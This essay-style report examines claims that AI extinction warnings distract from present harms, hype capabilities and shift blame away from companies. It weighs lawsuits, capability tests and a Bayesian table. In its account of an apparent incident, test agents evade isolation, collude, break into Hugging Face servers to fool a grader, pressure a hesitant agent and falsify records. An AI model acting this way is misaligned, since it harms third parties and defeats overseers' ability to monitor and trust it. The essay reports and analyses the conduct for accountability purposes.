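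On 14 October 2026, five weeks after Coxon's resignation, eight American states sued OpenAI over present harms, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The attorneys general argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice, helps people plan violent attacks, and coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states sued under state consumer protection laws and accuse the company of a reckless pursuit of profit. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants to work with states on policies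 for all AI companies.

In October 2026, when extinction talk might have been expected to distract public officials from present harms, eight attorneys general acted on those harms. All but Arizona's are Republicans, so they were hardly acting as allies of the AI ethics community. They could use existing consumer protection law, so they did not need a new law or time on a crowded legislative calendar. The same approach had won $942 million from Meta.

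The suits are weaker evidence than their dates suggest, because cases like these take months to prepare. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, well before Coxon resigned, and British Columbia sued in September. The eight states had probably decided to sue before extinction returned to the news. Their number is also hard to compare with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, as a critic might, because the two cases differ in many ways. The smaller number could reflect caution, party politics or an earlier stage of the litigation.

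The states also raised both kinds of danger together. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they complained about AI agents that hack computers as well as about harm to children and the deception of adults. Hacking is not extinction, but after the summer's break-ins it was a large part of what frightened people about AI. A prosecutor who wants to show that a company is careless can use both a rogue agent and a chatbot that encourages suicide to support the same case.

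The harms in these suits differ from most of those the critics list, though. The attorneys general are pursuing injuries to chatbot users, many of them children, and almost any voter can imagine being the parent. Hanna and Bender were mostly writing about people who never chose to use the system that hurt them, such as a tenant whom a screening program rejects or a suspect whom facial recognition misidentifies. Those people could be completely neglected even if there were many lawsuits over teenagers and chatbots. Extinction talk might contribute to that neglect, but so might the fact that they are often poor and have little political influence, which was true before anyone worried about superintelligence.

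### What would show displacement

Researchers could use Coxon's thread to study whether extinction news displaces other AI coverage, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* knew it was coming. They could use coverage from the preceding months to predict how many articles on present harms each outlet would have published in the second half of September, and compare that with the actual number. They could also compare outlets where the same few reporters cover all AI stories with outlets where separate desks handle technology, courts and labour. If displacement occurs, it should be largest where the same people have to write both kinds of story. Researchers would need to follow the outlets for several months, since editors might only have postponed the missing stories.

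An experiment could test whether extinction warnings reduce public concern about present harms by making people choose between causes. Participants could read real news for weeks, rather than five headlines for a minute, and then divide $100 among charities that work on discrimination, chatbot safety, extinction and something unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets. The unrelated cause matters because people might fund extinction work by giving less to malaria nets, and no less to the other AI causes. Repeating the second Zurich experiment in Britain would also be useful.

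Foundations' records could show whether concern about extinction has drawn money away from work on present harms. It would be evidence of this if a funder cut programmes on present harms in the year it took up AI safety, especially if similar foundations that stayed out of AI safety kept theirs. Minutes or rejection letters that give the reason would be stronger evidence.

Researchers could look for displacement in legislatures by following individual bills. It would look like a draft that loses its sections on discrimination or surveillance while gaining sections on catastrophic risk, or a committee that cancels a hearing on one to hold a hearing on the other. Staff who worked on the bill could say whether the two changes were related. If they produced letters in which a company's lobbyists urged them to address extinction instead of discrimination, that would support the claim that companies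 intend the distraction, as well as the claim that it happens.

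## How extinction warnings are said to inflate what AI can do

The hype claim is that extinction talk could benefit a company by making people think more highly of its products, even if it displaced no other topic. This sounds backwards at first. After Coxon resigned, the journalist Kat Tenbarge reposted a sceptical thread about him and received a flood of messages. Some came from anxious people, and some from people who couldn't see what anyone gains by saying that their own industry is working towards human extinction. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) considers this a fair question and answers that apocalyptic announcements are a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation.

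In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick paper to warn that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport uses the comparison to argue that the AI companies' warnings are absurd. But Ford would presumably sell fewer trucks after such a paper, so anyone who claims that extinction warnings are hype has to explain why AI companies wouldn't lose sales in the same way.

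### From a warning to a sale

According to this argument, when someone inside a company warns that its technology could kill everyone, people conclude that the technology must be extraordinarily powerful and therefore worth a great deal. Investors then put in money, businesses buy the product, and officials defer to the engineers who claim to understand it. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, because otherwise it is hard to say what investors are paying for.

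An extinction warning makes AI sound powerful, but that is weaker evidence of commercial value than it seems, because something can be dangerous without being useful. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people and was of no use to any business. The inference is more reasonable for AI, because the danger people fear comes from general competence, and a system that could outwit everyone would have abilities that almost any business could use. But customers also want a system that does as it is told, and an extinction warning suggests that this one might not. The warning therefore makes the product seem more capable but less reliable, and it isn't obvious which will matter more to customers.

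Investors may be easier to impress with such warnings. Shares in an AI company would be worthless if AI killed everyone, but so would houses, cash and government bonds, so an investor who cares only about returns can ignore that outcome when comparing investments. That leaves the futures in which people survive and the technology is as powerful as the warning implied. A smaller disaster, however, could ruin one company and leave its rivals standing. On this reasoning, an investor might worry more about lawsuits against the company than about extinction.

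Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and has made people who don't know the technology more likely to accept wrong answers. If he is right, inflated claims help cause present harms as well as distract from them. But his argument applies to every kind of overstatement, and an optimistic advert could mislead a hospital manager as easily as an extinction warning could.

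The general idea has respectable scholarship behind it. Sociologists have studied technological expectations for more than twenty years. They have noticed that collective excitement mobilises resources, brings in new participants, puts pressure on people to respond faster and clouds their judgement, according to an essay from 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science. Most of this work concerns promises, so the hype claim also assumes that fear has the same effects as excitement.

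### Criti-hype and the two-sided coin

Critics now call this "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in a 2021 essay for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His main targets were academics, journalists and film-makers rather than people inside companies. They accepted promoters' claims that a technology would transform everything, but said the change would be bad rather than good. For example, a critic who says that Facebook's advertisements can control people's minds is repeating roughly what Facebook would like its advertisers to believe. Such criticism feeds on hype because the hype gives it an audience, and it feeds hype because it spreads the promoters' claims to people who would have distrusted them from a salesman.

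Vinsel discussed criti-hype in a podcast from Vice, whose hosts applied it to fears that an artificial general intelligence will fire all the nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips. The meaning had shifted by 2026, when *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, used the word for exaggerated self-criticism that technology companies put out to promote their own products. Vinsel had usually meant criticism from outsiders who were taken in by the hype. His version is more useful for the effect reading, since it doesn't require anyone to have planned the hype. It is also less comfortable for AI ethics, because a researcher who attacks a hiring program but trusts the vendor's brochure about what it can do is producing criti-hype too.

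Richard Seymour gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and he points out that such fears were part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, when it had nothing to sell. But he argues that insiders who warn of extinction are still presenting their own work as supremely important and in need of unprecedented investment. His point about OpenAI's founding is hard to reconcile with the summary of Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), which describes AI doom as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

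Seymour thinks the exaggeration comes from the word "goal". Engineers train a language model to make the gap between its predictions and the correct answers as small as possible, and they may call this the model's goal because the description helps them predict what it will do. Seymour accepts that as a convenient way of speaking, but he objects when people treat the goal as a real cause inside the machine that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off, preventing changes to its objectives and gathering resources. He sees a language model as a fixed function that has no inner life, does not persist over time, and has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. His claim is about agency, so a model that was superb at mathematics would not refute it.

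Bender and Hanna give the best-known statement of the hype claim in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that doomers, who expect powerful AI to bring catastrophe, and boosters, who expect it to bring abundance, are "two sides of the same coin". In their account, both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will be beneficial in the end if people handle it well. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney repeated the passage in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), nine days after Coxon's thread.

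Boosters' claims about AI were easy to find that summer. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, Bender and Hanna recorded an episode of their podcast about long essays on "superhuman AI" by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. According to the notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), Sam Altman had declared the previous month that the world was already in "the Singularity", the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow.

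Not everyone who fears extinction fits the description. Coxon was open to a temporary ban, which would be a strange position for someone who thinks development is inevitable. Others in AI safety don't expect a good outcome in any scenario. Doomers and boosters do both believe in AI's power, but people can share a belief because it is true. In 1950, promoters of atomic energy and campaigners against atomic weapons both correctly believed that splitting uranium released an enormous amount of energy.

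Still, the coin comparison explains how a fierce public debate about AI can skip the question of whether it works. This will happen, for example, if a television producer invites one guest who thinks AI will cure cancer and another who thinks it will kill everyone. Whether the omission misleads viewers depends on what AI can do.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

The hype claim is that extinction warnings exaggerate AI's capabilities and make money for the companies. Either part could be true without the other, so a lucrative warning could still be accurate. Evidence about capabilities is much better than it was in 2023, and much of it counts against the critics' view.

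On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This matters for an argument about hype because nobody has to trust Anthropic's account of the result. Critics have good reason to want such checks. Bender and Hanna's podcast notes link to a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster about what they describe as OpenAI trying to take credit for his work.

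Hacking is a closer test because it is one of the abilities that frighten people. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general aim.

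A reader of *The AI Con* might have taken this admission as a boast, and what OpenAI did next would have supported that reading. Within weeks of presenting the ability as a hazard, OpenAI used it to promote GPT-6 Astra. When it launched the model in September, the company listed cybersecurity among the fields in which it said the model led the world, and advertised a score of 100 percent on a test called ExploitBench.

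But the statement was also accurate. The British government's AI Security Institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs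 that finished. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected Zero Energy to hold for a lot longer. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, and that the institute had switched off the safeguards that limit the public version. These conditions limit what anyone should infer about a break-in at an actual company, but they don't show that OpenAI had invented the danger, particularly as GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the test.

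The critics have a stronger case on ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marks the results as it would mark an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that most benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train a model for the benchmark, so a high score can exaggerate how well the model will do office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the marks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the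 most important findings.

Freelance work shows a similar gap, though it is closing fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a paid project, in fields such as architecture, animation or data analysis, at least as well as the professional who originally did it. The best agent managed 2.5 percent of projects when the index began. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the figure at 15.8 percent, for Claude Fable 5. The center also published the 2023 extinction statement, and a test that the best model fails about five times out of six would be a poor way to exaggerate what AI can do.

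These results contradict several of the critics' statements. Tenbarge wrote that apocalyptic claims rest on "literally nothing", which was already untrue of AI's capabilities when she wrote it and is even less true now. Jones wrote that Coxon had offered no evidence, although Coxon had cited the summer's security incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Bender and Hanna called the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin and "even nonexistent". It may still be thin, but many of those scenarios involve a machine that can break into a well-secured network by itself, and such a machine now exists. The phrase "stochastic parrot" is also now a poor guide to what these systems can produce, since the proof is correct whether or not Claude understands the Riemann hypothesis.

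Marcetic's worry about premature use still partly holds. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Anthropic's model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts. But he thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Such an uneven system may be more dangerous in a hospital than an obviously bad one, because a doctor who has seen it succeed forty times will be less likely to check the forty-first answer. Salesmen who call AI a replacement for the whole staff are therefore still exaggerating, though less than critics who still call it a fancy autocomplete.

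### Why capability does not establish extinction risk

A very capable system would kill everyone only if it also had a harmful aim, either its own or a user's, and a physical means of killing people everywhere, including on remote islands and in submarines, and if nobody stopped it. The Riemann proof is barely relevant to these conditions. The Zero Energy test is relevant to one of them, since a system that can break into networks could copy itself to other computers or take control of equipment, but the institute's staff had told the models to break in.

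Seymour's argument about goals still partly holds, because nothing in the test shows that Astra wanted anything. But his comparison with a thermostat looks weaker. A thermostat doesn't form a hypothesis about why the boiler has failed and build a tool to repair it. The Astra models took an aim from the testers and, over many hours, worked out intermediate aims of their own. This is what people in AI safety mean when they say that one goal can generate others. It doesn't seem to matter much to the owner of the network whether those intermediate aims were "real causes" or regular outputs of a function. Whether a model would pick up a harmful final aim that nobody gave it remains an open question.

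In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, which helps in interpreting the Zero Energy results. They are a strong reason for companies to improve their security now, even if the chance of extinction is zero. Proving that humanity is doomed would take much more argument than these results provide, but it is also a mistake to dismiss them as hype on the grounds that extinction is a fantasy.

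### Whether the warnings pay

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Investors bought them even though Coxon had accused the company ten weeks earlier of gambling with people's lives. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the sale totaled about $81 billion and that the shares rose 17 percent on their first day.

The share sale was a spectacular success despite a public warning of extinction, but that doesn't show that the warning helped. Investors might have paid more because of Coxon's warning, ignored it, or paid somewhat less than they otherwise would have for a company whose products were selling well. The same doubt applies to Serazio's point that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the 2023 pause letter. The products improved enormously over those years, and investors would probably have noticed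 without the warnings. A success like the Riemann proof, which Alpöge released the day after the shares began trading, is also a much more direct advertisement than a warning, because it demonstrates the technology's power without suggesting that it might kill its customers.

The public has reacted badly to the warnings. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of American adults held that view and only 8 percent thought development was too slow. A Quinnipiac poll from the month before, which Our World in Data included in a comparison of surveys, found 73 percent somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An industry that relies on public goodwill for data centres, contracts and lenient laws is unlikely to want this reaction. Even so, alarm could be helping the companies attract investment while losing them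 voters' support. People can fear a technology and still use it every day, as many do with cars, and most people who answer polls don't decide how pension funds invest.

Consumer advertising suggests that marketing departments don't expect fear to sell chatbots. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and describes themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, with AI shown organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. He argues that companies have to make an unpopular technology seem authentic before people will let it into their lives. This implies that consumers need reassurance, which is hard to reconcile with his view that extinction warnings are part of the same sales pitch. He could reply that the commercials are for households and the warnings impress investors. In that case, defenders of the hype claim should limit it to capital markets rather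 than say that fear sells AI to everyone.

The Zurich experiments give some support to the first step of the argument, since the extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing existential risks. But Hoes and Gilardi were asking about AI's capacity for harm. A reader could easily come to believe that AI is more likely to destroy civilisation without believing that it is any better at office work such as preparing invoices.

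A researcher could test whether warnings increase demand by showing three versions of a product description to managers who buy software for their companies. One would describe only what the product can do, another would add that its makers fear it could cause human extinction, and the third would instead add praise from the makers of the same length as the warning. If the managers offered more money after reading the warning than after reading the plain description, that would support the hype claim. The praise version would serve as a control, because any added comment from the makers might raise the price, whatever they said.

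Share prices could help test whether extinction warnings affect investment, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded when Coxon resigned on 8 September. A researcher studying that resignation would have to look at companies such as Google and the chip manufacturers, whose share prices depend on much else. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so the next time an employee resigns with an unexpected warning, a researcher can compare how its shares and other technology shares move over the following hours. The researcher would need several such events to conclude much, because Anthropic's share price moves a great deal even without them. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45 percent above it by 4 December.

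### What a sales motive does to a warning

Even if critics are right that extinction warnings benefit large technology companies, it doesn't follow that the danger is probably invented. A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows why.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI companies, 100 have dangerous systems and 900 have safe ones. A person who knows only this should think that any given company has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If 80 percent of the dangerous companies issue a warning, and 10 percent of the safe ones do so by mistake, there will be 80 warnings from dangerous companies and 90 from safe ones. Since 80 of the 170 companies that warn are dangerous, a warning should raise the person's estimate from 10 percent to 47 percent.

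Next suppose that warnings are so profitable that 80 percent of the safe companies issue them too. Dangerous companies now issue 80 of the 800 warnings, or 10 percent, and safe companies issue the other 720. A warning is no longer evidence either way, so the person should keep the 10 percent estimate they had before hearing it. They have no reason to go lower, because the profit motive is not evidence about the machines.

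The table includes two further cases, and also gives the right estimate for a company that stays silent.

| Dangerous companies that warn | Safe companies that warn | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 6% | 22% |

If the sales motive is moderate and 40 percent of safe companies warn, a warning still nearly doubles the estimated probability that a company's AI is dangerous. A warning lowers that estimate only if safe companies warn more often than dangerous ones. This could happen if a company with a dangerous model stayed silent for fear of lawsuits or a ban, as tobacco companies kept quiet about a product they knew was lethal, while a rival with a weak model warned of extinction to attract investors. A critic who wants to treat warnings as evidence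 of safety needs to argue that something like this is happening, which can't be established just by showing that the speaker has shares to sell.

The figures also differ between speakers. Coxon gave up his unvested shares, so his warning is better evidence than one from a chief executive just before a share offering, though not much better if a harmless system would have frightened him just as much. Many sincere people can be wrong at once, especially when they work in the same building and read the same essays. Fifty warnings from colleagues who persuaded each other are therefore much weaker evidence than fifty independent ones.

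Jones describes the situation in the third row of the table. He writes that when a new catastrophe is announced, he has no idea whether it is really catastrophic or whether "an IPO lurks around the corner". Yet he calls the existential threat "very real", and names rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure. He complains that constant exaggeration has made it impossible for the public to recognise a true alarm. That is a reason to want evidence from people who have nothing to sell, and for hacking, such evidence arrived. Someone who suspected in August that OpenAI was advertising Astra was right to give its statement little weight. By December they could ignore OpenAI and look at eleven completed runs by a government institute. Nobody can run that kind of test for extinction, so the motives of those who warn of it matter more.

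## How talk of rogue machines is said to move blame from companies

The worry behind the responsibility claim is that even an accurate warning about a dangerous machine can lead people to blame the machine instead of the company that built it. Gebru told The Markup in 2022 that calling language models intelligent lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". By September 2026 she had many more cases to point to, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed over the summer that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers, as Slabe (2026) recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.

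Gebru asked "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" in her *WIRED* interview that month, in a passage that Moskovitz (2026) copied into a Mastodon post. She said that when a bridge falls, nobody analyses whether it was ethical or sentient. People ask "who is the person who built this bridge to be so flimsy?" She added that anyone who builds a bridge needs permits.

In October she went into more detail in an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). She said OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit flaws in software, and the models did what they had been trained to do when tested. She blamed the testers for not cutting the test environment off from the internet. She thought the incident showed that the company lacked basic security, and that it was absurd to present it as a super-powerful AI running out of control.

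Gebru applied the same reasoning to a military case. An AI system had reported that an ordinary merchant ship was carrying nuclear material, and American forces were preparing to board it when an officer noticed that the report was AI-generated and wrong. Gebru insists that the blame belongs to people. She would hold the vendor to account if it had advertised the system misleadingly or pushed it into a use it wasn't fit for, and she would also blame users who act on unverified intelligence.

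Gebru thinks the companies intend this effect. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that executives market their systems as "all-knowing" and lobby for "self-policing" to avoid being held "liable through existing laws". Truthout republished the interview as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). Three days earlier, it had run an op-ed by the computer scientist Talia Ringer under a line accusing AI companies of trying to "launder responsibility for tools they created".

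### Escaped, decided, released

The choice of verb affects what readers ask next. If a newspaper writes that the agents "escaped", readers wonder why they wanted to get out. If it writes that the model "was released without safeguards", readers can tell that somebody released it, but the passive lets the writer leave out who. "OpenAI tested the model without safeguards" names the company, so readers ask why it did that. "Decided" implies more agency than "escaped", because only something that weighs options can decide, while gas can escape without people excusing the gas company.

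OpenAI used both vocabularies in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It wrote that its models "circumvented controls" and that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It also wrote that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards", a phrase that leaves out who had reduced them.

The critics' preferred verbs can also mislead. In August a group of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says the company "released" an experimental model. But the model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI kept for internal use, so a law that applied only to released models would not have covered it.

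### The break-in at Hugging Face, told twice

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of the attack. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read, or sorted by machine, about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

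On 8 July OpenAI started a set of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, including those working on the same problem. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

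Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the intruders were trying to get the answers to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of making contact. But they believed the automatic grader would also check how they had got the answers and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked and fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers on the first night and passed.

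In the language of agency, the story goes roughly like this. Hundreds of agents, many of them stuck on problems nobody could solve, discovered one another. They pooled what they knew, and one began assigning work to the others. They decided to deceive their examiner and searched a stranger's computers for its secrets. Some recognised that this was probably outside their assignment and carried on. One hesitated over the harm it might do, until another ordered it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. At least one refused to take part. A few falsified the records of their actions.

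The incident can be described as a product failure. OpenAI trained a model in a way that reinforced cheating, then tested it on 898 problems, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved. It gave the model an enormous amount of computing power to keep trying, without the safeguards it puts on its public products. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages on a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a security incident on 5 July didn't know the board existed. Their staff repaired the damaged service and the tests resumed. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI took three more days to find out that its own software had broken in.

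Every detail in both versions comes from METR, OpenAI or Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and the two versions don't contradict each other. The first doesn't mention OpenAI, which is Gebru's complaint. A reader who had only that version would blame a swarm that nobody can fine, question or sack. The second includes dates and managers who missed warnings, and it explains why the attack could happen and why it went on for days. OpenAI's technical report has a section on how the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

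But the product-failure version doesn't explain why the agents went after Hugging Face, why hundreds of them joined in, or why they kept going when they already had the answers. Someone who knew only that version would probably assume that the software was after the answer key, and would lock the answers away more securely. That would not have helped, because the agents no longer needed them.

Gebru's remark that the models did what training had taught them to do is about half right. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype, and that the training then reinforced it. This supports her point, since the company chose the training. But no one had trained the agents to attack Hugging Face in particular, and several of them wrote in their reasoning that doing so was arguably unauthorised, which makes the case different from a bridge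 collapse.

### Why engineers study how a bridge moved

Engineers do sometimes have to study a bridge's behaviour. On 7 November 1940, four months after it opened, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. To find out why, engineers tested models in wind tunnels and worked out how the deck had moved. The investigators reported that designers had not realised that wind could do this to such a large bridge. That finding reduced the blame on the bridge's designer, but later designers could not plead the same ignorance, and wind-tunnel tests became normal for long suspension bridges.

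The best reply to the responsibility claim is that people may need an account of how a system behaves to predict and prevent the next accident, and once they have one, the maker can no longer claim to be surprised. The events of early July give this some support. When the shared service failed, OpenAI's security team treated it as an ordinary fault. The team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. OpenAI dates the rebuilt service to 8 July, and on that day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. The team had fixed the fault without knowing that the agents were cooperating to get around such fixes. If the people who saw the messages in May had explained this to the team, it might have kept the tests switched off.

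METR wants this sort of inquiry to become routine. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it has asked companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated. The investigations would examine the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Gebru might object to the word "motives", and an engineer could probably use "patterns of behaviour" instead. Whichever term is used, asking how training produced them means asking what the company did.

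Treating a system as goal-directed doesn't excuse its maker, either. Employees have goals, but courts regularly make employers pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work. Saying that a dog decided to bite is likewise not much of a defence for its owner.

Some of the best evidence for the responsibility claim, however, comes from how METR's investigation was set up. OpenAI limited the scope to what the agents did and thought between late June and 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned remedies. Outsiders therefore examined the agents' conduct, while OpenAI reported on its own conduct with help from advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text. METR took no payment, though it used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. Its staff wrote that they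 knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

Gebru told The Paper that this was not a real audit, and that experienced security specialists should examine the companies' practices. She also doubts METR's independence for other reasons, but she has a point about the scope. METR didn't set out to audit OpenAI's security, and no outsider has published an audit of the managers' decisions as detailed as METR's account of the agents' reasoning.

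Some people who take extinction seriously drew the same conclusion. METR's report also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One reader there blamed the restrictive terms entirely on OpenAI. The reader wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, even if legislators had to compel it. In the same discussion, someone asked for the name of the agent that had refused to join the attack, so that people could honour it. Treating software like a person in this way did not prevent blame from falling on OpenAI.

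### What existing law can do

Whether a company can escape liability by saying that the machine acted alone depends on the legal standard. American computer-crime law mostly punishes people who break in on purpose, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, so "no human directed it" could be a strong defence. Slabe describes the agents as acting autonomously but still wants to prosecute the company, and proposes filling this gap in the law with a new corporate offence for preventable harm by AI agents.

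Under negligence law, a plaintiff has to show that the company was careless and that a reasonable company would have foreseen this sort of harm. Talk of unpredictable machines could help the defence by suggesting that the harm was hard to foresee. Under strict liability, the company pays for the damage however careful it was, so it gains nothing from arguing that its AI agents behaved unpredictably. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) recommends that standard for AI, arguing that it would move risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue.

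Gebru says that the United States already had mechanisms for holding AI companies responsible, and that President Trump instead gave them the privilege of regulating themselves, a reference to the voluntary safety standards of September 2026. Others are less sure about the existing mechanisms. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents at all. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, observed that plaintiffs had had little success against technology companies in court. She agrees with Gebru that the problem lies with the makers more than the technology, and proposes requiring AI engineers to hold a licence to build commercial products. Bridge builders already need permits and professional licences before they build, so the bridge comparison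 supports adding new rules as well as enforcing existing ones.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, in a test of existing law. He alleges, as quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company knowingly tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". According to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings that OpenAI missed in May should help him argue that.

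He relies on laws that aren't specific to AI. Xinhua reports that these are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had told the public about only 27 cases.

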